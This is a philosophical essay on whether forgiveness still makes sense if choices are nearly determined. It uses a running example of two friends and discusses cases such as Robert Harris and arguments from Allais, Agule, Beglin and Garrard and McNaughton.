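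Allais is right that Ben can't forgive Anna while he thinks of her as a kind of clock. But he doesn't have to think of her that way just because her choices have causes. Unlike a clock, Anna can understand that she hurt him, and that understanding may help cause what she does next time. Allais also points out that an optimist and a pessimist may know the same facts but attend to different ones. This suggests how Ben could reasonably dwell on Anna's apology instead of the morning he spent waiting for her, even if he believes both had causes. Allais would answer that this isn't enough if he still thinks less of Anna, and she is right that a man who says he's no longer angry but will never trust his friend again hasn't forgiven her. But what Ben dwells on may gradually change how he thinks of Anna as well as how angry he feels.

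Allais's own solution also has a problem. If Anna's beliefs and desires don't determine her choice, it is hard to see why she should get credit for choosing well, which is the problem of luck again. Allais accepts, with Kant, that we can't explain why a person chose as she did beyond saying that she chose it. That seems a lot to accept without explanation just to make sense of forgiving minor wrongs, such as a missed appointment.

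The International Forgiveness Institute's blog post *What Are the Implications for Forgiveness if We Take the Materialist Perspective* goes further, arguing that if other people's influence explains someone's behavior, the blame passes from him to his father, then to his grandmother, and so on until everyone shares it. Without free will, it claims, wrongs would only appear to be wrong, and forgiveness would become acceptance of everyone, whatever they did.

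Acceptance of that kind would indeed differ from forgiveness and be close to condoning. But Ben need not accept what Anna did just because he knows where her habits came from. The International Forgiveness Institute also describes a fairly modest kind of freedom. Its example is a daughter whose mother's misbehaviour has made it hard for her to control her temper, though she can still control it to some degree. Compatibilists believe in that sort of self-control, and skeptics can too, since near-determinism doesn't threaten it. If forgiveness needs only this much freedom, the post gives no reason to think that it depends on an uncaused choice.

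### Whether what survives is forgiveness

Ben can therefore think that Anna doesn't deserve to suffer and still have a complaint against her to give up. She knowingly let him down, she is answerable for it, and he was entitled to an explanation and some effort to put things right. If he gives up that complaint for good, he does more than let the matter go, but he doesn't excuse her or condone what she did. This seems close enough to what people ordinarily mean by forgiveness to be called that.

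However, Ben can't spare Anna any deserved suffering, because she didn't deserve any. Someone who thinks forgiving is mainly waiving a right to retribution will conclude that skeptics still use the word but no longer mean the same thing by it. Forgiving is also somewhat less generous on their view, since nobody gives anything up by waiving a right he never had. But Ben still gives something up if he tells Anna that she needn't make amends. In small quarrels between friends, that is often most of what the person who apologises hopes for.

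Whether Ben had a complaint to give up matters more than whether to call this "forgiveness". If he tells Anna that there was nothing to forgive because nobody can help what they do, he dismisses her apology as a mistake, since he is saying that, strictly speaking, she didn't treat him badly. If he says that he forgives her, he agrees with her that she treated him badly and gives up his complaint.

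It also matters whether Ben has given up the complaint or merely calmed down. Reading about determinism might make him less angry even if he hasn't forgiven her. If he had only calmed down, he could fairly bring up the hospital again the next time she was late, but if he had forgiven her, she could fairly ask him not to.

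## Whether people should forgive more

Ben can forgive Anna even if he believes that causes from before her birth settled her choice. Some people think this belief also gives him a reason to forgive her, and they sometimes quote the French saying "Tout comprendre, c'est tout pardonner" (to understand all is to forgive all). If the saying is true, near-determinism gives everyone a reason to forgive far more than they do now, because every wrong has causes that somebody could in principle understand.

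### The argument from understanding

The saying doesn't explain why understanding should lead to forgiveness. Ben might fill in the argument like this:

1. If I had had Anna's genes and history, and the same offer that morning, I would have gone to the lake too.
2. So it is only by luck that I am not the one who broke the promise.
3. I shouldn't hold something against a person if only luck kept me from doing it myself.
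4. Therefore, I should forgive Anna.

Near-determinism makes the first premise almost certain, but Ben learns little from it. Someone with all of Anna's genes and history would be Anna or an exact copy of her, not Ben, so he learns only that Anna did what she did. To learn anything about himself, he has to imagine a smaller change. Suppose Anna's parents had adopted him as a baby. He might have grown up to take promises as lightly as she does, or he might have reacted against his parents and never broken one. If near-determinism is true, his genes and the details of his childhood would have determined which, but Ben can't tell which from near-determinism alone.

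Even if Ben would have done what Anna did, it isn't clear that he should forgive her. In *In Defence of Unconditional Forgiveness*, Garrard and McNaughton discuss the remark "There but for the grace of God go I", which some people hear as an excuse. They reply that it would be an excuse only if nothing the speaker might do could be very bad, which nobody can seriously believe. If Ben would have gone to the lake, he too would have treated a friend badly. Realising this may humble him, but it doesn't make what Anna did any better.

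### Robert Harris

The best-known test of the saying is the case of Robert Harris, a murderer Gary Watson discussed in his essay "Responsibility and the Limits of Evil" (1987). Agule retells the case in *Being Sympathetic to Bad-History Wrongdoers*, drawing on Watson's essay, court records and newspaper reports. In 1978 Harris and his brother wanted a car for a bank robbery, so they kidnapped two teenagers, Michael Baker and John Mayeski, who had stopped to buy lunch before a day's fishing. Harris promised not to hurt them and then shot them both. He chased Baker into the bushes and told him to stop crying and die like a man. Afterwards he laughed about the killings and ate a hamburger the boys had bought.

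Harris was born months early because his father, drunk and suspecting his wife of infidelity, had attacked her. His father beat him with a bamboo cane, sexually assaulted his sisters, and would load a gun and tell him to run. His mother came to resent him and abandoned him when he was 14. He spent most of his early teens in youth facilities and prisons, where he was raped several times and twice tried to kill himself.

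Most readers feel horror at the first half of this story and pity at the second, but the pity doesn't replace the horror. Pete Wilson, the governor of California, expressed compassion for "Robert Harris the child" while refusing Harris clemency. Watson thought we are "unable to command an overall view" of Harris's life that would let us blame him without ambivalence.

This counts against the saying, at least as a prediction about how understanding affects people. Its defenders can answer that nobody understands all of Harris's life, and that the horror would fade if we could trace every cause. But a full understanding would include what the two boys went through in the canyon, and the more vividly people imagine that, the worse the murders seem. The case also shows how much the first premise of Ben's argument leaves out. Harris's father mistreated the whole family, and Harris's brother took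 part in the kidnapping but didn't join Harris in eating the boys' lunch. Near-determinists can say that other causes made the brothers different, but then a reader who thinks "with that childhood I would have done the same" is guessing about those other causes.

Philosophers usually treat the ambivalence as evidence about responsibility. Perhaps the abuse damaged Harris's ability to respond to reasons. A psychiatrist testified that he had antisocial personality disorder, and doctors later offered evidence of brain damage. Or perhaps, as Pereboom thinks, Harris's history only makes it easier to notice that nobody is the ultimate source of their own actions.

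Agule explains readers' mixed feelings about Harris differently. Harris may deserve both blame for what he did and sympathy for what he suffered. But someone who blames him wants to see him worse off and keeps noticing his malice, while someone who sympathises wants to help him and keeps noticing his suffering. Nobody can fully do both at once, so readers feel torn even if Harris was entirely responsible. Agule also applies this explanation to people manipulated by scientists, which challenges Pereboom's argument about Professor Plum. We may hesitate to blame Plum because we pity him, not because he is blameless. Pereboom could reply that he doesn't hesitate to blame many other unfortunate wrongdoers, but Agule has at least shown that pity for a wrongdoer isn't good evidence of his innocence.

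A related worry is that people who might have turned out like Harris are in no position to blame him. Wallace raises this as a problem for Strawson's theory in *Responsibility and the limits of good and evil* (2018), noting that anyone's actions can be explained by their history. However, people normally lose their standing to complain because of what they have done, not what they would have done in other circumstances. A tax cheat sounds hypocritical when he condemns other tax cheats, but an honest taxpayer doesn't, even if he would have cheated had criminals brought him up. It would also be cruel to tell Michael Baker's parents that they may not condemn their son's murderer because they might have become murderers themselves.

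### The case for forgiving more

A better argument starts with resentment instead of with what Ben would have done. Some philosophers think that victims ought to resent serious wrongs. Jeffrie Murphy held that a victim who doesn't resent an injury fails to care about her own worth, so forgiving needs a special justification. In *Fitting Attitudes and Forgiveness*, Pettigrove (2021) replies that resentment is only one of several responses that may fit the same wrong. Compassion also fits if the act was a cry for help, sadness if the victim had greatly admired the wrongdoer, and chagrin if she did the same thing to someone last week. She can also hope that he will come to see his mistake. People can't feel all of these at once, because anger involves wanting its target to suffer and compassion involves wanting suffering to end. Pettigrove therefore asks why anger should come before the others.

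Near-determinism strengthens his case. It removes the justification for whatever part of Ben's resentment depends on origination, but not for his sadness about the friendship or his hope that Anna will change. Ben therefore has less reason to put anger first.

The argument works best for small faults. Agule admits that when he blames a friend for something minor, he starts to notice her other flaws. If Ben blames Anna, he might likewise remember that she talks too much and never returns books. *Defending Elective Forgiveness* (Agule, 2023) explains this by arguing that blaming someone partly means making the wrong a priority. A judge may process parking tickets all day without resenting any of the drivers, then on her way home shout at one who has blocked the crossing. The offence is the same, but now it matters to her personally. To forgive is to stop giving the wrong this priority in dealing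 with the person who did it, while still believing that they were to blame.

Thinking about causes can help with that. It reminds Ben that the missed lift was one event in a long life, and that much of the rest of Anna's life had nothing to do with him. A late arrival or a thoughtless joke may then seem hardly worth a complaint. The same thinking doesn't make Harris's murders seem small, and nobody should want it to.

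Forgiving can also mend a friendship. Pettigrove quotes Fred Luskin, who says that people who learn to forgive become less angry, less depressed and more hopeful. These benefits are good reasons to want to forgive, but they may not be reasons to forgive. Pettigrove compares people who have such reasons to a couple whose parents arranged their marriage before they met. Each can see that life will go better if they love each other, but neither yet knows anything lovable about the other. Similarly, the prospect of lower blood pressure gives Ben a reason to try to forgive Anna, but he still needs to see something in her or the situation that makes forgiving her appropriate. The benefits would be just as large if determinism were false.

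### Harm that continues

Tom Clark believes that seeing the causes of a wrong cools anger, but he rejects the French saying. On twc3, he objects that a wrongdoer may still be doing harm, in which case other people are right to be angry and determined to stop him. For example, it would be strange for Ben to forgive Anna for leaving people stranded if she is at the lake again while another friend waits.

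Garrard and McNaughton think that forgiving is compatible with resistance. Their main example is Gordon Wilson, who lay in the rubble after a bombing in Enniskillen, holding his dying daughter's hand, and forgave the bombers at that moment. In their view he could have gone on to oppose terrorism and support the bombers' punishment, since forgiving meant only that he gave up his hostility and wished them well. In a more everyday example, a man's friend borrows his car and crashes it, then does the same with the replacement. He can forgive her for both crashes and still refuse to lend her a third car.

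Whether Clark's objection succeeds depends on what forgiving involves. If it means wishing Anna well, Ben can forgive her and still stop asking her for lifts. If it means giving up moral protest, as Pereboom proposes, Ben would give it up just when it might do some good. A skeptic who adopts Pereboom's account therefore has a reason to wait to forgive until the harm has stopped.

### A reason that covers everyone

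Near-determinism also doesn't help Ben decide whom to forgive. Suppose Anna has apologised, while her colleague Clare laughs about the friend she left stranded and plans to do it again. If the causes of Anna's choice are enough reason to forgive her, Ben has the same kind of reason to forgive Clare. Those causes also existed before either of them did anything wrong, so by the same reasoning Ben could forgive Anna today for every wrong she will do in the next forty years.

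Forgiving is a response to a particular act, which is a problem for someone who accepts part of this argument and says that Ben should forgive everyone. Ben's complaint is that Anna remembered his appointment and preferred the lake, and he gives it up because of something that bears on it, such as her apology or their long friendship. The fact that all choices have causes bears on this complaint no more than on any other, so although it can count in favour of forgiving in general, something else has to explain why Ben considers this matter closed.

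### Pressure on victims

If people came to believe that understanding leads to forgiveness, they would probably expect more forgiveness from victims. A woman who stayed angry would then look ignorant as well as bitter, as if she hadn't thought hard enough about her attacker's childhood. This pressure would fall more heavily on women. Agule mentions the philosopher Alice MacLachlan's doubts about how often people push women to forgive, and suggests that people do this by pushing women to adopt certain priorities, such as keeping the peace.

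A theory of free will that implied victims should forgive would put them under the same pressure that some already feel from religion. Garrard and McNaughton, writing for general readers, describe Julie Nicholson, a vicar in Bristol whose daughter died in the London bombings of 7 July 2005. She felt that her faith required her to forgive the killers, found that she couldn't, and resigned.

Anger can also be valuable to victims even when giving it up would make their lives easier. Agule draws on Amia Srinivasan's argument that although Black Americans might often do better by letting go of their anger at racial injustice, that anger is also a way of fully appreciating that the injustice is wrong. Srinivasan thinks that forcing people to choose between doing better and fully appreciating the wrong is a further injustice. Skeptics can reply that sadness and protest also recognise a wrong, but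 even if that is true, it doesn't entitle them to tell victims which response to have.

These points are objections to demanding forgiveness, not to offering it. Clark's worry about continuing harm strengthens them, since a wife pressured into forgiving a violent husband may also feel that she has to stay.

### Condescension

Forgiveness can also insult the person forgiven. In *Unconditional Forgiveness and Normative Condescension*, Beglin (2021) describes Odette, who cancels dinner with her friend Akeem for the third time. She says she is worried about her job and he should be more understanding. He says this doesn't excuse neglecting their friendship. A few days later she starts to think he was right, but before she can tell him, he leaves a message saying he forgives her.

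Odette agrees that she was in the wrong, but she may still be offended because Akeem has decided alone what the quarrel was about and how it ends. Beglin thinks that friends normally work out the meaning of a wrong together, through complaints, explanations and apologies, and that someone who forgives without waiting for this treats his own moral judgment as the only one that counts. He compares such forgiveness to paternalism, which can be insulting even when the paternalist is right. If Akeem had merely suggested that they forget about the dinner, he would have left room for Odette to see it differently.

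Near-determinism can make the condescension worse. If Ben rings Anna before she has said anything and tells her that he forgives her because, with her parents, she could hardly have turned out otherwise, he skips the conversation in which she might have defended herself or admitted she was wrong. He also tells her why she is the way she is, and she could fairly answer that she would rather he shouted at her.

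Beglin thinks forgiving the unrepentant is sometimes acceptable. He admires the families who publicly forgave Dylann Roof for murdering their relatives in a Charleston church, although Roof said he felt no remorse. They had no duty to consider Roof's racist views, and by forgiving him they refused to give those views any weight. But Beglin thinks something is still lost in such cases, because the victims have to settle the matter without the wrongdoer.

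His objection is convincing when friends can still talk to each other. It is less convincing when the wrongdoer is dead or has refused for years to discuss what he did. In Anna's case, Ben can answer it by asking for her side first.

### Whether forgiveness is ever required

Many philosophers hold that forgiveness is elective, meaning that whether to forgive is up to the victim. *Forgiveness and Moral Luck* (Telech 2024) distinguishes a strong and a weak form of this claim. In the strong form, a victim may always forgive a wrongdoer who has done nothing to make amends, and may always refuse to forgive one who has done everything possible. In the weak form, the victim may do either only on some occasions.

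In *Against Elective Forgiveness*, Milam (2018) argues against the idea that forgiveness is optional by nature. People forgive for reasons, and most reasons for doing something can add up to a requirement. He argues that nobody has explained why reasons to forgive should be different. Hieronymi and Miranda Fricker also think that a sincere apology can sometimes settle whether to forgive. On Fricker's view, blame is meant to get the wrongdoer to see what she did, so it no longer has a purpose once she sees it.

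Agule answers that blame does more than that, since it can help victims protect themselves and keep their self-respect. It is also an emotion, and emotions can be reasonable without being useful. An athlete who has lost a match doesn't need to show that her disappointment serves a purpose. Similarly, Anna's apology doesn't change the fact that she left Ben waiting, and if that still matters greatly to him, he may reasonably stay resentful for a while. What matters to him depends largely on the sort of person he is and wants to be, so Agule concludes that forgiving is largely up to him.

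The disagreement is narrower than it sounds. Milam discusses cases in which refusing to forgive seems plainly wrong, and Agule accepts that there are some. In one, a man forgets to update a client and his coworker has to calm the client down. The man apologises and takes on extra work, but weeks later the coworker still resents him. Agule thinks this resentment is wrong because the coworker cares far too much about a small inconvenience and far too little about a colleague.

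If Milam is right that reasons can require forgiveness, near-determinism can't be a very strong reason. It applies to every wrong, so if it were very strong, it would require Michael Baker's parents to forgive Harris. At most, it could make forgiveness required when an apology has almost done so already. If Agule is right, Ben may decide how much the causes of Anna's choice matter to him. His decision will have causes too, but it will still express what he cares about, which seems to be all that Agule's view requires.

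Telech points out that being forgiven can depend partly on luck. He imagines two students who each trick a friend into going on a camping trip, where a fraternity humiliates the friend. The students are equally to blame, feel the same remorse and make the same apology six months later. One friend forgives and the other doesn't, and Telech supposes that both friends are justified. Whether a wrongdoer is forgiven then depends partly on whom she happened to wrong. Anna may be lucky that she stranded Ben and not someone who would have stayed angry for longer and been equally entitled to do so. This doesn't oblige anyone to forgive, but people who have been forgiven shouldn't take it as proof that they are better than people who haven't.

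### Forgiving without an apology

Garrard and McNaughton defend unconditional forgiveness, which doesn't depend on whether the wrongdoer repents, so any reason for it must already exist when the wrong happens. They reject Trudy Govier's view that respect for a person's capacity to change is such a reason. Good people can become bad, they argue, and nobody thinks that is a reason to stop admiring them, so a bad person's unused capacity to become good is no reason to treat him as if he had become good.

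Garrard and McNaughton appeal instead to human solidarity. They argue that human beings share a nature that includes some dreadful tendencies, and so have reason to care about each other, much as members of a family do. Most of us, they think, would have done something comparable to what the wrongdoer did, if not the same thing, in some fairly likely circumstances. A person who remembers this forgives from humility and doesn't claim to be the wrongdoer's superior, which at least partly answers Beglin. Beglin replies that people want others to take their views seriously as well as to sympathise with their weakness.

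Near-determinism supports one part of this argument. It implies that character has causes, so a decent person owes much of her decency to conditions she didn't choose. But it doesn't follow that she came close to being cruel. To show that, Garrard and McNaughton need evidence from history and psychology about how ordinary people behave under pressure, and their argument would be just as good if some choices were undetermined.

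Solidarity covers everyone, so it may have the same difficulty as near-determinism in explaining why Ben should forgive this wrong now. Garrard and McNaughton can partly avoid this difficulty because they think forgiving a serious wrong is admirable but usually not a duty. They also think repentance helps, because a repentant wrongdoer comes to see the act as his victim does, which makes it easier for her to see him as one of us. In an article for general readers, they describe Eric Lomax, whom Japanese soldiers tortured in a prisoner-of-war camp. Decades later one of the torturers, who had spent his life trying to make amends, asked for forgiveness, and Lomax eventually forgave him. If solidarity was a reason to forgive, Lomax had that reason all along, but he needed to see the man's remorse before he could act on it.

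### Forbearance

Much of what people hope to get from the argument about understanding is forbearance, a general readiness to be patient with other people's faults, rather than forgiveness. Clark says that determinism encourages forbearance, and Garrard and McNaughton also conclude that our common weakness is a reason for it. Ben forgives Anna for something she did, but he can be forbearing with people who have not yet done anything to him. Forgiving her means giving up his complaint, while being forbearing may only mean delaying it, stating it more gently or deciding that it isn't worth making. He can also be forbearing while he is still finding out what happened, when it would be too early to forgive.

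Forbearance is a fitting response to a reason that applies to everyone. The fact that all choices have causes doesn't show Ben which complaints to give up, but it can make him slower to take offence, readier to ask for an explanation and less inclined to wish anyone harm. Forbearance doesn't require him to decide what Anna's act meant without consulting her, so it avoids most of Beglin's objection. A victim can also be forbearing and still refuse to forgive, as long as she doesn't seek the wrongdoer's suffering for its own sake. *Moral Grounds for Forgiveness* similarly argues that some of the grounds people offer for forgiving may lead to admirable responses, but that it is a mistake to call those responses forgiveness.

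Too much patience can turn into condoning. If Ben says nothing the fifth time Anna lets him down, he is probably condoning her behaviour, however well he understands her. He can be patient without condoning it if he keeps his temper and tells her every time that she has let him down.

The argument from understanding therefore supports forbearance directly and forgiveness only indirectly. Someone who no longer thinks that Anna ought to suffer may find it easier to accept her apology, so people who became more forbearing would probably also forgive more. Their reasons for forgiving would be ones they already recognise, such as apologies and old friendships.

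Near-determinism applies to Anna's view of herself too, and Clark hopes it will make people less needlessly self-critical. Someone who would tell a friend to stop brooding over a missed lift can reasonably tell herself the same. But Anna should be more careful with this thought than Ben, because she benefits from it and is the one who can change her behaviour. Ben becomes less angry when he remembers that her parents taught her to take promises lightly, but if Anna remembers it the next time she gets a better offer, she may use it as the kind of excuse Smilansky worries about. She can use what she knows about her upbringing to work out what to do differently, and she can go easier on herself once she has told Ben the truth, but she can't release herself from the apology she owes him.

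### What would settle the dispute

Experiments could help resolve some of these disagreements. Agule reports Kirstine la Cour's suggestion that philosophers tell stories like Harris's in the opposite order, with the childhood before the murders. If the order changed how much people blamed Harris, their mixed feelings could not simply reflect a judgment about how responsible he was, since the facts would be the same. Researchers could test Beglin's claim by asking people who have wronged a friend how they felt about being forgiven, and comparing those who had a chance to explain themselves with those who didn't. They could also check whether being forgiven bothers people more when the friend tells them they couldn't help what they did.

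Researchers could test whether encouraging forgiveness harms victims by following victims in churches, support groups and families that strongly urge it. They would need to ask the victims privately whether they had wanted to forgive, and whether the wrongdoer had hurt them again within a year or two. Comparing these groups with ones that teach only patience and honest complaint would show whether those bring most of the benefits of forgiveness with less risk.

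No experiment can show whether a fact that is true of every wrong is a reason to give up a complaint about one of them. Anyone who believes that it is has to explain what Anna's apology adds, since Ben would have had the same reason to forgive her if she had never apologised.
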